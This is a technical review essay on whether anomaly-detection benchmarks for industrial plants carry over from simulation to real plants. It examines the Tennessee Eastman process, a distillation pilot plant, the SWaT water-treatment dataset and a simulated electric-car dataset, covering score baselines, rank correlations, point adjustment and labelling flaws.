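A sensible rule is that an omission matters only if it affects the property under test. Whether it does can depend on the length of the forecast. Giordano and Sjöberg (2018), in *Black- and white-box approaches for cascaded tanks benchmark system identification*, found that linear models predict the real tanks well from recent measurements. A model needs a fairly precise description of the nonlinear effects to reproduce a whole recording without such measurements. Schoukens and Ljung report that a Gaussian process model had an error of 0.057% when it predicted only the next reading and 4.62%, about 80 times as much, when it had to simulate the recording. The latest measured level already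 reflects any overflow, so a model that predicts only four seconds ahead hardly needs to account for it.

The same rule applies to the three-tank scenarios. Scenario 1, which tests how a forecaster handles a dead sensor, can leave out overflow if the levels stay well below the rim. In Scenario 4, overflow can matter because the flows are 50% higher. Suppose a filling phase normally raises the level in a tank from 2 to 8. With 50% more inflow, the equations raise it to 11, but the level in a real tank 10 high would stop at 10.

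The missing rim could affect the comparison between networks. If unfamiliar high levels caused the GRUs' and Transformers' large errors in this scenario, a rim might have reduced those errors. The MLP, which performed well without a rim, might have forecast water above the top of the tank. Nobody has run the simulation with a rim, so the effect could also be small.

Leaving controllers out of the simulation does little harm to a test of new valve settings, provided the settings are realistic, but it removes one of the main dangers from a test of sensor faults.

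### The same methods on both records

Measurements are needed to show which omissions change a benchmark's conclusions, because reasoning of this kind can only identify candidates. The research unit's earlier comparison with the Tennessee Eastman process can't separate the causes because it involved two different plants. The paired distillation records allow a much cleaner test. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* proposes using them to develop and compare detectors, and to train networks that make simulated curves look like measured ones, but it reports no detector results of its own.

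Such a test would need three scores for each detector:

1. its score on the simulated records of the 36 anomalies that the simulator covers
2. its score on the measured records of the same 36 anomalies
3. its score on the measured records of all 71 anomalies

Comparing the first and second scores would show the effect of missing physics and noise, because the faults are the same. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of missing faults, because all the data are real. If the detectors' ranking stayed the same in the first comparison but changed in the second, developers should work on new faults rather than better equations. To measure the effect of missing variety, a researcher could train the detectors on a narrow range of operating conditions and test them on the rest.

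The comparison would have to use only quantities that appear in both the simulated and the real records. The simulated records include the composition of the liquid at every stage of the column, which the plant's sensors do not measure, and a detector with access to it would have an unfair advantage. With only 36 anomalies, a lead of three or four could easily be due to chance, so the test could reveal a large change in the ranking but not which of two similar detectors is better.

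## Whether scores and rankings carry over to real plants

An operator deciding whether a detector is good enough to install needs its simulated score to carry over to the real plant, while someone choosing between detectors needs only the ranking to carry over. Suppose three detectors have F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a simulated plant and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a real one. The simulated scores are far too high, but an engineer who picked the detector with the highest score would still get the best one. If the real scores were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 instead, the simulated average would be exactly right, but the engineer would have picked the worst detector.

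### The drop in scores

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* compares 30 detection methods, the largest comparison so far. Of these, 26 are deep networks and four are simple statistical methods. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues trained and tested each method on the Tennessee Eastman process and on three datasets from the continuous distillation plant in Straubing. They used the same software throughout and limited each method to 24 hours of computing time.

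On the simulated plant, the methods averaged an F1 score of 0.859 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.906. On the pilot-plant data, they averaged 0.532 and 0.361. No method scored above 0.718 on any of the three pilot datasets, but 29 of the 30 did on the simulation.

The paper gives three reasons to expect lower scores on real data. Faults in the real plant develop gradually, so their early effects look like normal variation. Controllers compensate for a fault and shift its effects from the controlled readings to flow rates and heating power, where a detector may miss them. The real sensors are also noisier than the simulated ones. The paper concludes that engineers should not treat the lower scores as a failure of the methods.

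The simulator's faults and controllers are more like the real plant's than this suggests. A bigger problem is that the comparison does not adjust for how common anomalies are in each dataset.

### What labelling everything anomalous would score

Anomalies make up 25% of the test data for water, 41% for butanol and water, and 36% for the fuel additive. A detector that labelled every sample anomalous would have an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the proportion of anomalies, so it would score 0.40, 0.58 and 0.53 on these data. The same detector would score 0.91 on the usual simulated test run.

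The formula applies to ordinary F1, which counts individual samples. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* uses a variant from *TimeSeAD* (Wagner, Michels and colleagues, 2023) that is designed for time series. It gives every anomaly the same weight in the recall, however long it lasts, and slightly penalizes a detector that splits one anomaly into several alarms. Labelling everything anomalous covers each anomaly with a single unbroken alarm, so recall is 1. Precision is almost exactly the share of anomalous samples, so the baselines are practically the same as for ordinary F1.

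The table compares them with the results that Hartung and colleagues list for each method, under the assumption that the simulation has the usual 83% of anomalous samples.

| Test data | F1 of labelling everything anomalous | Average F1 | Methods above the baseline | Precision-recall area of random guessing | Average area | Methods above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman | 0.91 | 0.859 | 1 of 30 | 0.83 | 0.906 | 26 of 30 |
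| Water | 0.40 | 0.428 | 28 of 30 | 0.25 | 0.216 | 9 of 30 |
| Butanol and water | 0.58 | 0.538 | 8 of 30 | 0.41 | 0.376 | 1 of 30 |
| Fuel additive | 0.53 | 0.629 | 28 of 30 | 0.36 | 0.491 | 30 of 30 |

The drop in F1 is therefore not evidence that real data are harder. From the simulation to the average of the pilot datasets, the useless detector's score falls by 0.41, more than the 0.33 drop in the real detectors' average.

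Measured by precision-recall area, the methods did worse on two of the three real datasets than on the simulated data. Most beat random guessing on the simulated data, but only nine did on the water data and one on the butanol data. On the fuel-additive data, all 30 did. The average scores in the paper can't be used to tell how much worse the methods got.

The 83% is an assumption because the paper does not give the share of anomalous samples in its simulated test data. TimeSeAD, the software library behind the study, uses a version of the simulation with 500 runs for each of the 20 faults and 500 without a fault, but its documentation doesn't specify at which sample the anomaly labels begin. The supporting information describes faulty runs as faulty from start to finish, which would make the share even higher. The useless detector would score no more than the average method only if at most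 75% of the samples were anomalous. If the faults begin at the usual time, about one test run in ten would have to be fault-free, compared with one in 21 in the standard data.

An earlier study of the same simulator, *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023), supports this reading. It tested 27 methods and found that all of them scored highly. Eight had the same F1 score to four decimal places, 0.9333, including an untrained network. Labelling every sample anomalous gives this score if 87.5% of the samples are anomalous. The study does not report the share, but it is hard to see how eight different methods could otherwise have got the same score. Another eight methods scored below 0.9333.

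The untrained network still had a precision-recall area of 0.979, well above the 0.875 that guessing would give. An untrained autoencoder outputs values close to zero, so its reconstruction error probably measures little more than how far the readings are from their usual values. If that is enough to detect most of the simulated faults, many of them must be very obvious.

The baselines for the pilot data are only approximate. According to its documentation, TimeSeAD tries every possible threshold and returns the highest F1 score. One of those thresholds labels everything anomalous, so no method should score below the baseline, but 22 methods did on the butanol data. Hartung and colleagues may have set the thresholds differently or averaged the scores of separate runs.

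F1 scores don't carry over even between two datasets from the same simulator. *Fault diagnosis*, from the documentation of the ICE software library, describes an extended Tennessee Eastman dataset in which each run lasts 100 hours and the fault begins after 30. Because 70% of the samples are anomalous, labelling every sample as anomalous gives an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.91 on the other dataset.

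The same problem arises in applying a pilot-plant score to a factory. The example detector in the earlier F1 table scores 0.73 when 10% of the samples are anomalous. It scores 0.26 when only 1% are, as might happen in a well-run factory, although the detector itself is no worse. An operator would learn more from the detection rate and the number of false alarms per week.

### Other reasons for the drop

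The pilot data allow a rough test of the paper's explanation. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* describes the faults in the butanol process as gradual and those in the fuel-additive process as very gradual. The fuel-additive process also responds more slowly, over 30 to 60 minutes instead of 10 to 30. Both processes have the same noise and run under automatic control. If gradual faults were the main difficulty, the methods should have done worse on the fuel additive, but they did much better, even after allowing for the share of anomalies. These results don't support the explanation, but two datasets can't refute it, since they also differ in other ways.

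The difference in training data may matter more. On the simulated plant, detectors learn from fault-free runs. In the pilot data, anomalies make up 20% of the training samples for water, 24% for butanol and 4% for the fuel additive. Unless these were removed before training, the detectors could have learned to treat faults as normal. The methods did best on the fuel additive, which had the smallest share of anomalies.

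However, fault-free training did not solve the problem in an earlier study. *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data* (Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 methods on the same plant, operated with water, and trained them only on five fault-free runs of about 1,000 time steps each. Fifteen of the methods had F1 scores below 0.3. The researchers suspected that they had too little data, which is another difference from the simulation, which provides 500 fault-free training runs. But the fuel-additive process supplied the least data of the three, only 30 hours for training and testing together.

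None of these explanations accounts for all three datasets. Changing one factor at a time could separate them, and most of this would be easy to do on the simulator. Researchers could raise the noise to 1%, make the faults grow slowly, shorten them, or mix faults into the training data, and see which change lowers the scores to those on the pilot plant.

### Whether the order carries over

LSTM-VAE, a recurrent network that learns a compressed statistical description of normal data, had the highest F1 score on the simulated plant. It also came first on the fuel-additive data, but 13th on water and 23rd on butanol. LSTM-2S2-P, a forecasting network, came 28th of 30 on the simulation but first on both water and butanol.

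Spearman's rank correlation summarizes such comparisons. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. None of the studies reports it, so the table gives values calculated from their published results.

| Rankings compared | Methods in both | By F1 | By precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and fuel additive | 30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
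| Simulation and butanol | 30 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Simulation and water | 30 | 0.08 | −0.63 |
| Butanol and water | 30 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Butanol and fuel additive | 30 | −0.07 | 0.38 |
| Fuel additive and water | 30 | 0.16 | −0.21 |
| Simulation in 2023 and in 2026 | 24 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Water in 2024 and in 2026 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

With 30 unrelated methods, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±0.36 in about one of every 20 comparisons. By that standard, the simulated ranking partly predicted how the methods ranked on the fuel-additive data but did not predict how they ranked on the butanol data. On the water data, the ranking by area under the precision-recall curve was nearly the reverse of the simulated one.

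The last two rows show that unreliable measurements alone do not explain these low values. When researchers tested the same methods on the simulator three years apart, the order by precision-recall area was largely the same. The order by F1 was not, which is unsurprising because eight methods in the first study had practically the same score. The order on water also held up fairly well between 2024 and 2026, although the two studies may share some recordings. If a ranking repeats with a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8, even a perfect simulator could not be expected to predict it much better, but the values for the simulation and the pilot data are far lower.

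The water results also show that a method's score can drop sharply while its rank barely changes. The hybrid network MTAD-GAT had an F1 score of 0.91 on water in 2024 and 0.48 in 2026, but it only fell from first to second among the 16 methods that both studies tested.

Results on one pilot dataset do not predict results on another any better than simulation results do, so the simulator alone is not to blame. By F1, the average correlation is 0.18 both between the simulation and a pilot dataset and between two pilot datasets. By precision-recall area, the average is −0.01 between the simulation and a pilot dataset and 0.07 between two pilot datasets. These correlations are low even though the three pilot datasets come from the same plant, with many of the same sensors and the same researchers. LSTM-VAE came first on both the simulation and the fuel additive, so an engineer choosing a detector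 for the butanol process would have picked it from either set of results.

Wagner and colleagues had found much the same outside chemistry. They compared 28 methods on two collections of data from computer systems, one of 15 datasets and one of six. No method ranked in the top three on both collections, and methods that did well on one generally did poorly on the other. The rank correlation between the two average rankings was 0.13.

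### What the simulated ranking is still good for

GenAD and AnomalyTransformer had the two lowest F1 scores on the simulated plant and on all three pilot datasets, so the simulation did identify the worst methods by that measure. Without them, the average correlation between the simulation and the pilot data falls from 0.18 to about −0.02, so they account for all of the agreement. This fits the rule that failing an easy test is more informative than passing it. But GenAD also had the largest area under the precision-recall curve of all 30 methods on the fuel-additive data, so its anomaly scores contained useful information that its F1 score did not reflect.

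Choosing the method that won on the simulation was a mediocre strategy. That method, LSTM-VAE, averaged 0.561 over the three pilot datasets, compared with an average of 0.532 across all the methods and 0.590 for the best single one. Choosing it would have achieved about half of the possible improvement over the average method. Most of that gain came from the fuel-additive data.

Many of the differences in rank are also too small to matter. On the water data, the methods in places 10 to 25 had F1 scores between 0.428 and 0.438. Retraining could easily change their order, and an engineer would lose almost nothing by picking the wrong one.

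The more general advice that researchers drew from the simulation carried over less well. Hartung and colleagues concluded in 2023 that reconstruction-based methods, which try to reproduce normal readings, were "the methods of choice". Three hybrid methods, which combine several techniques, came 17th, 23rd and last of 27. A year later, the same three took the top three places on the pilot plant's water data. The rank correlation between simulation and plant in that study is −0.16. Muraleedharan and colleagues concluded that improving and comparing methods on synthetic data is not enough to produce good detectors for real plants.

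Software cannot yet be relied on to pick a detector automatically. *mTSBench* (Zhou et al., 2026) tested three recent selection methods, and even the best was far from optimal.

### Deep networks and simple methods

A benchmark that ranks 30 methods in the wrong order might still give the right answer to a broader question, such as whether deep networks are worth the extra effort. Two publications summarize the pilot-plant results differently on this question. An abstract that Hartung and colleagues published in February 2026 stated that simple techniques often matched or beat more complex models. Its example was principal component analysis (PCA), which describes many correlated readings with a few combinations of them. The paper published in June states that deep networks "consistently outperform shallow baselines" on the real data.

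The published tables support the first summary better for typical deep networks and the second better for the best ones. PCA had an average F1 score of 0.545 over the three pilot datasets. Of the 26 deep networks, thirteen scored higher, twelve scored lower and one tied. But the best deep network on each dataset had a higher F1 score than all four simple methods.

The paper's summary table overstates the gap between deep and simple methods, however. It lists 0.624 for the best deep method and 0.562 for the best simple one. The first number averages the best deep score on each of the three datasets, and those scores come from two different networks. The second is the score of a single method, WMD-AD. The best single network scored 0.590, so the gap between single methods is 0.028, not 0.062. The best of 26 candidates will also tend to beat the best of four by chance.

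The simple methods had the highest average precision-recall area of any group on the pilot data, at 0.384. WMD-AD was the only method that beat random guessing on the butanol data, but it had ranked 26th on the simulated plant. An engineer who relied on the simulation would probably have rejected WMD-AD.

### Four forecasters on tanks and on recorded data

The studies by Windmann and colleagues allow a similar comparison for robustness. Four architectures appear both in their test on simulated tanks and in their 2025 test on recorded data with artificial faults. The table ranks them by degradation under sensor faults on the tanks and by the 2025 robustness score.

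| Architecture | Degradation on simulated tanks | Rank | Robustness score on recorded data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 3.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 3 |
| GRU | 9.0 | 2 | 0.59 | 1 |
| TCN | 14.9 | 3 | 0.45 | 4 |
| Transformer | 40.9 | 4 | 0.47 | 2 |

Of the six pairs among the four models, three are in the same order in both studies (the GRU beats the TCN and the Transformer, and the MLP beats the TCN) and three are reversed. Kendall's rank correlation (the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total) is therefore 0. Neither study reports this calculation.

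This comparison of rankings proves very little. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly about 4% of the time and have a correlation of exactly 0 a quarter of the time. The order of the MLP, the TCN and the Transformer on the recorded data is also practically arbitrary, because their scores are only 0.02 apart but vary between datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.26.

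The two tests also used different faults, network settings and forecast lengths. Applying the 2025 disturbances to the simulated tanks would remove most of these differences and give nine architectures to compare instead of four.

The Transformer degraded 13 times as much as the MLP on the tank, but it was not clearly less robust than the MLP on the recorded data. This comparison rules out a general weakness of the Transformer architecture as the explanation for the tank results.

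### How robotics measures a simulator's predictive value

Robotics researchers have a standard way to test whether simulator results carry over. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned a laboratory room, built a virtual copy of it, and tested nine navigation models in both. Each model had to steer a robot to a given point. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the simulated and real results, and called it the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. A value near 1 means that models with better results in simulation also do better on the robot, even if all the simulated scores are too high.

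The correlation for the rate at which the robot reached its target was only 0.18 with the simulator settings from a 2019 competition. The main reason was that some models had learned to exploit an error in the simulated physics. The virtual robot slid along walls when it hit them, which let it take shortcuts that a real robot could not. The correlation rose to 0.84 after the researchers changed the simulator's settings.

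This case is encouraging for simulated plants because the researchers only needed to find the flaw that favoured some models over others, not build a perfect simulator. The missing rim in the three-tank equations could be such a flaw, and measuring the correlation before and after adding the rim would show whether it matters.

These correlations are uncertain, however, because they come from only nine models. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and about 0.4 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.84. Adjusting a simulator until it ranks nine models correctly may also overfit it to those nine, so the improved simulator needs to be tested on models that weren't used to adjust it.

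A correlation also gives all differences equal weight, including those too small to matter. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore adds a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. When the simulator puts two models in the wrong order, the size of the error is the difference in their performance on the real robot. The measure is the average of each model's largest such error. On the water data, swapping the methods ranked 10th and 25th would count for almost nothing. Ranking LSTM-VAE above LSTM-2S2-P, as the simulation did, would count as an error of 0.09.

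### What a study of process plants would need

Unlike the robotics studies, *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* compares two different processes instead of a plant and its simulated copy, and it retrains every method on each dataset. The robotics studies apply a stricter test, in which a model trained in simulation has to work in the real world without retraining. Retraining is more relevant for a benchmark that helps engineers choose a method to train on their own data, but a company that has no data yet and wants to train on a simulation needs the stricter test.

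The paired distillation records most closely resemble the scanned room and its virtual copy. A study based on them would also have to keep the share of anomalies the same in both versions, or use the area under the ROC curve. Otherwise it would have the same problem as the comparison of F1 scores.

Such a study would also need many methods. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within 0.2 either way takes nearly 60, about twice as many as in the largest study so far. The methods should also differ from each other more than the many LSTM variants in these comparisons do. Researchers should train each method several times from different random starting points to measure how consistent each ranking is across training runs.

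Finally, the study would need a second real plant, as a baseline for the correlation between the simulation and the first. If that correlation is 0.4 and two real distillation plants agree no better with each other, the simulation is as good a guide to one plant as a recording from the other, and much cheaper to obtain.

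## Whether recorded data are a sound standard

The comparisons so far between simulated and real plants have treated the score on recorded data as correct. But if a recording has wrong labels, or if a detector with no skill can score well on it, a simulator that ranks detectors differently may not be wrong. SWaT, the water-treatment data that Windmann and colleagues used in their 2025 robustness test, is the best case to examine because so many researchers have used and criticised it.

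### A miniature waterworks under attack

*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes the plant, which is at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It is a small working version of a city's treatment plant and produces about 19 litres of clean water a minute. The water passes through six stages: a raw-water tank, chemical dosing, fine filtration, ultraviolet lamps that destroy leftover chlorine, reverse osmosis, and storage. Each stage has its own controller. The researchers recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second for 11 days. They ran the plant normally for the first seven days and attacked it 36 times over the last four.

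In most of the attacks in SWaT, the attackers replaced sensor readings with false ones before they reached the controllers. For example, they raised the level reading of one tank to 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. The controller responded by pumping water out of the tank, and the real level fell below its lower limit. SWaT therefore contains the physical response to a false reading, which nobody can get by falsifying a recording afterwards.

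Even the basic facts about the data are uncertain. iTrust, the centre that distributes the data, reports 41 attacks on its web page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. Wagner and colleagues count 495,000 readings in the normal file and 449,919 in the attack file. At one reading a second, the files cover 5.7 and 5.2 days, not seven and four.

Windmann and colleagues report 449,919 observations, the same number as in the attack file. If they used that file, the "undisturbed" readings on which they measured the clean error in the robustness test already contained attacks.

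### Labels that stop too early

A plant can behave abnormally long after an attack ends, so labels based on the attack's start and end times can miss some abnormal behaviour. Goh and colleagues considered the labelling straightforward because they had logged these times for every attack. In one attack, they switched off a pump and held a level reading at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes to make the raw-water tank overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle. A detector that raised the alarm throughout those two hours would be correct, but about nine tenths of its alarm would count as false under the labels.

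Wagner and colleagues found a similar problem at a dosing pump, whose signal spikes shortly after a labelled attack. Other attacks took effect only after a delay, so their labels begin too early. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, a 2021 comparison of detectors, also reports that the start and end of one attack did not match any entry in the official list.

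One attack also dominates the scores. It lasted almost ten hours, while the average attack lasted about ten minutes. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) puts its share at around 65% of all anomalous time steps. The effect on F1 is easy to calculate for two detectors that never raise a false alarm:

- One that finds only the long attack has a recall of 0.65 and an F1 score of 0.79.
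- One that finds every attack except the long one has a recall of 0.35 and an F1 score of 0.52.

Most operators would prefer the second detector. The 2021 comparison avoided this problem by cutting the long attack to 550 seconds, which reduced its share of the anomalous readings to about 3%. Shortening the attack also lowered the share of anomalous readings in the test data from 12% to about 5%, so F1 scores on the shortened version can't be compared with those on the original.

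### Normal operation that changed

A detector learns what is normal from the first file, so normal operation should look similar in the second. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) tested this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The level of the raw-water tank had a similar distribution in both files, but many other channels differed greatly, including one for the water's conductivity.

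*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports that the baselines of SWaT's chemical analysers shifted by 18 standard deviations between records, and leaves their data out of training. A detector with an alarm limit of three standard deviations would flag such an analyser permanently.

The studies explain the change differently. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* attributes it to electrochemical drift, a sensor fault. Wagner and colleagues suspect that some attacks had lasting effects on the plant. If they are right, a detector that keeps raising the alarm is detecting real damage in data labelled normal. Wagner and colleagues conclude that evaluations on SWaT are "highly unreliable".

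Real plants drift too, so a shift alone is no reason to reject the data. *CANDI* (2026) and *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) use SWaT to test detectors that adapt to changing conditions, and *CANDI* describes the labels of its benchmarks as high-fidelity. But accurate labels matter even more in such a test, because if the after-effects of an attack are labelled normal, a detector that learns to ignore those effects will score better.

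### Flaws that many benchmarks share

SWaT's problems are common. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) found four recurring flaws in popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA and other sources.

The first is triviality. Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of basic code solves it, such as a rule that flags any unusually large jump between two readings. Such rules solved 316 of the 367 series in the Yahoo benchmark, or 86%. That figure overstates how well the rules would work in practice, because Wu and Keogh used the known answers to find the best settings for each series. But it shows that most of these anomalies are too obvious to justify a complicated network.

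The second flaw is an unrealistic density of anomalies. In some NASA series, a single anomaly fills more than half of the test data. Many anomalies in one series also make scores hard to interpret. Wu and Keogh imagine a weakening pump that underfills a tank on ten consecutive days. A detector that flags only the first day would save ten batches and one that flags only the last would save one, but both would be scored as finding one anomaly out of ten. Wu and Keogh would prefer exactly one anomaly per series. However, a test with very few anomalies gives little information about how many a detector would miss, so a high density can be a reasonable compromise.

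The third flaw is mislabelling. In one Yahoo series, a sudden dropout is labelled an anomaly while an almost identical one is not. The last flaw is run-to-failure bias, in which anomalies cluster at the end of the recordings because recording stops at a breakdown.

The SWaT dataset has no clear run-to-failure bias and is only partly trivial. Wagner and colleagues found that a simple limit on the readings of one flow meter could match several deep networks, mainly because it detected the ten-hour attack. Many of the shorter attacks did not show clearly in that meter's readings.

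Wu and Keogh published a replacement archive, which now has 250 series. Its labels are cleaner, partly because some of the anomalies are artificial. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes four of its blood-pressure series, in which the anomalies are added sine waves or random numbers. *PaAno* (2026) still lists inconsistent labels and unrealistic anomaly positions among the flaws of common benchmarks.

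### How point adjustment rewards guessing

A scoring rule called point adjustment also inflates many published scores. If a detector flags at least one reading within an anomaly, the rule counts every reading in that anomaly as detected. This raises the count of correct detections without changing the count of false alarms. The rule can seem reasonable because one alarm may be enough to send an operator to the plant.

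Suppose a recording has 1,000 readings, 100 of which belong to a single fault. A detector flags 50 readings at random, and 5 of them fall within the fault.

| | Correct alarms (TP) | False alarms (FP) | Missed readings (FN) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without point adjustment | 5 | 45 | 95 | 0.07 |
| With point adjustment | 100 | 45 | 0 | 0.82 |

Random guessing is even more likely to succeed when anomalies are long. A detector that flags 1% of readings at random has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one reading in a ten-minute attack sampled every second. If it did this for every attack in SWaT, its adjusted F1 score would be about 0.97.

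Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores can appear to match the state of the art under point adjustment. They also found that, without point adjustment, an untrained model was comparable to existing methods. An untrained network did similarly well on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, so both simulated and recorded benchmarks can have this problem.

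Sarfraz and colleagues measured the effect on SWaT. The last column of the table uses the F1 variant from Wagner and colleagues.

| Detector | Point-adjusted F1 | Ordinary F1 | F1 with equal weight for each attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |
| MERLIN | 0.934 | 0.217 | 0.286 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 |
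| TranAD | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.425 |
| Overall size of the readings | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.366 |

With point adjustment, random guessing scores higher than every other detector. MERLIN, which looks for unusual stretches in a series, scores almost as high, although its F1 score without the adjustment is the same as it would get by labelling everything anomalous.

The detector in the last row has no model. It squares the scaled readings at each moment, adds them up and takes the square root, yet its ordinary F1 score is close to those of the deep networks GDN and TranAD. All three scores are also close to the 0.79 that a detector would get by finding only the ten-hour attack. They fall by about half when every attack has the same weight, which suggests but doesn't prove that the three detectors found little else.

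Sarfraz and colleagues also trained simple linear models to copy the output of the deep networks. The copy of GDN scored 0.808 and the copy of TranAD 0.800, nearly the same as the originals, so the networks' extra complexity added almost nothing to detection on these data. Sarfraz and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using SWaT as a benchmark.

Newer measures are harder to exploit. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them with random detectors on six other benchmarks and found that none was easy to exploit in a single run. Some were vulnerable when Lyu reported the best of several random attempts. On affiliation F1, which gives credit for near misses according to their distance from an anomaly, the best of three attempts reached 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the series. Measures based on the ROC curve passed the same mark after about ten attempts,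 while those based on precision and recall barely changed. The area under the ROC curve is therefore good for comparing datasets with different shares of anomalies only if researchers report all their runs.

### What no recording contains

Even a perfectly labelled recording shows only one course of events. Goh and colleagues switched off the raw-water pump for 12 minutes, and their data cannot show how the plant would have responded to a 20-minute shutdown or to the same shutdown with a different level in the tank.

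A recording alone also can't show what caused a change, as in the disagreement about SWaT's chemical analysers. In a simulation, a researcher could run the same days again without the attacks and see whether the readings still shifted. With only the recording, an engineer would need other evidence, such as a calibration log or a water sample from the time.

Rare faults are a problem because a recording may contain only one example of each. If a detector finds that example, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 3% to 100%. If it finds 80 of 100 simulated examples with different starting conditions, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%, but this applies to the simulated plant, not the real one.

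An experimental plant can at least produce new recordings. iTrust has released several since 2015, including 105 hours of operation without attacks in December 2023. A researcher could use those hours to test whether a detector trained on the 2015 data still classifies the plant's normal operation as normal eight years later.

Results from one plant are also a poor guide to results from another. Sarfraz and colleagues tested the same detectors on WADI, a miniature water-distribution network connected to SWaT. The seven published methods ranked in a moderately similar order by ordinary F1 on the two plants, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, but MERLIN moved from last place to third. A waterworks in another city would differ from SWaT far more than WADI does.

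The choice of sensors can matter as much as the choice of plant. Some researchers use all 127 of WADI's channels and others use only 112. GDN's F1 score was 0.347 on the full set and 0.571 on the smaller one, so two studies can report very different results on nominally the same recording.

### A simulated car with clean labels

Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A Discrete-sequence Dataset for Evaluating Online Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Approaches* that the public datasets were too small, too uniform and too easy. They responded by creating PATH, a dataset from a detailed simulation of an electric car, with 16 signals that include motor speed, battery current and pedal positions.

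The car follows 33 standard speed profiles, such as city traffic or a motorway. Correia and colleagues simulated each profile 100 times with random battery temperatures and charge levels, and kept 3,273 normal runs. The same trip therefore looks different from run to run, and a detector has to distinguish a cold or nearly empty battery from a fault. They then changed the car or its surroundings to produce 284 anomalous runs:

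| Change | Anomalous runs |
|---|---|
| Regenerative braking switched off | 65 |
| Headwind of 5 metres per second | 64 |
| Cooling pump displacement reduced by 10% | 24 |
| Requested motor torque reduced by 10% | 65 |
| Wheel diameter increased by 10% | 33 |
| Driver's response time multiplied by four | 33 |

The simulation includes a driver model that keeps the car at its target speed. When the motor receives a lower torque request, the driver model presses the accelerator harder, so the fault spreads through a control loop as it would in a plant.

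For every anomalous run, Correia and colleagues simulated a control run with the same starting conditions but without the change meant to cause the anomaly. If the two runs were identical, the change had no effect and they discarded the anomalous run. A weaker cooling pump, for example, makes no difference while the battery is too cold to need cooling. This ensures that every labelled fault affected the data, and recorded data can't be checked as exactly.

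PATH is also difficult. Correia and colleagues tested six detectors, five trained on a mixture of normal and anomalous runs and one that needs no training. With thresholds chosen without labels, none had an F1 score above 0.03. With the best possible threshold, their own method, TeVAE, scored 0.56 and the others scored between 0.11 and 0.24. Four of the six apparently did no better than labelling every run anomalous, which would score about 0.15 if each run counted once. Training TeVAE only on normal runs raised its best score to 0.83.

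However, difficult data are not necessarily realistic. The paper does not compare the simulated signals with recordings from a real car, and the added noise is only 1% of each signal's standard deviation. The simulation also leaves out sensor faults and battery aging.

The headwind of 5 metres per second is an ordinary breeze, and any real car's records would include it as part of normal driving. It is an anomaly in PATH only because the normal runs have no such wind. The labels match the simulation's settings exactly, but an engineer might have a different view of what deserves an alarm.

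### What would make recordings a better standard

The distillation dataset instead documents real faults more carefully. It records onset times, as Goh and colleagues did, but more importantly, its labels separate the fault itself from the time before its effects appear and the time after its removal. With labels like these, a tester could exclude the two hours in which SWaT recovered from the pump attack.

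Such labels only partly resolve the objection, because the researchers still had to judge from the curves when a fault became visible and when its effects ended.

For now, recordings are more useful for checking a simulator's physics than its ranking of detectors. SWaT's raw-water tank took about five hours to fill from empty. If a simulation of the plant filled it in two hours under the same conditions, the simulation would be wrong, regardless of the quality of the attack labels. But if the simulation ranked GDN below TranAD, its disagreement with SWaT could easily be due to the ten-hour attack in the recording.

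To judge rankings, researchers would need recordings from several plants of the same type, and someone would have to confirm the cause of each fault without relying on the recorded sensors. An engineer could open a pipe to look for a clog, for instance, or check a suspicious level with a second instrument. Researchers would also need to repeat each fault under different operating conditions. Five small distillation columns, six types of fault and ten repetitions of each would take 300 experiments, about two and a half times as many as the German research unit carried out on its batch plant. The agreement among the five columns' rankings would show how closely a simulation's ranking could be expected to match that of any one column.
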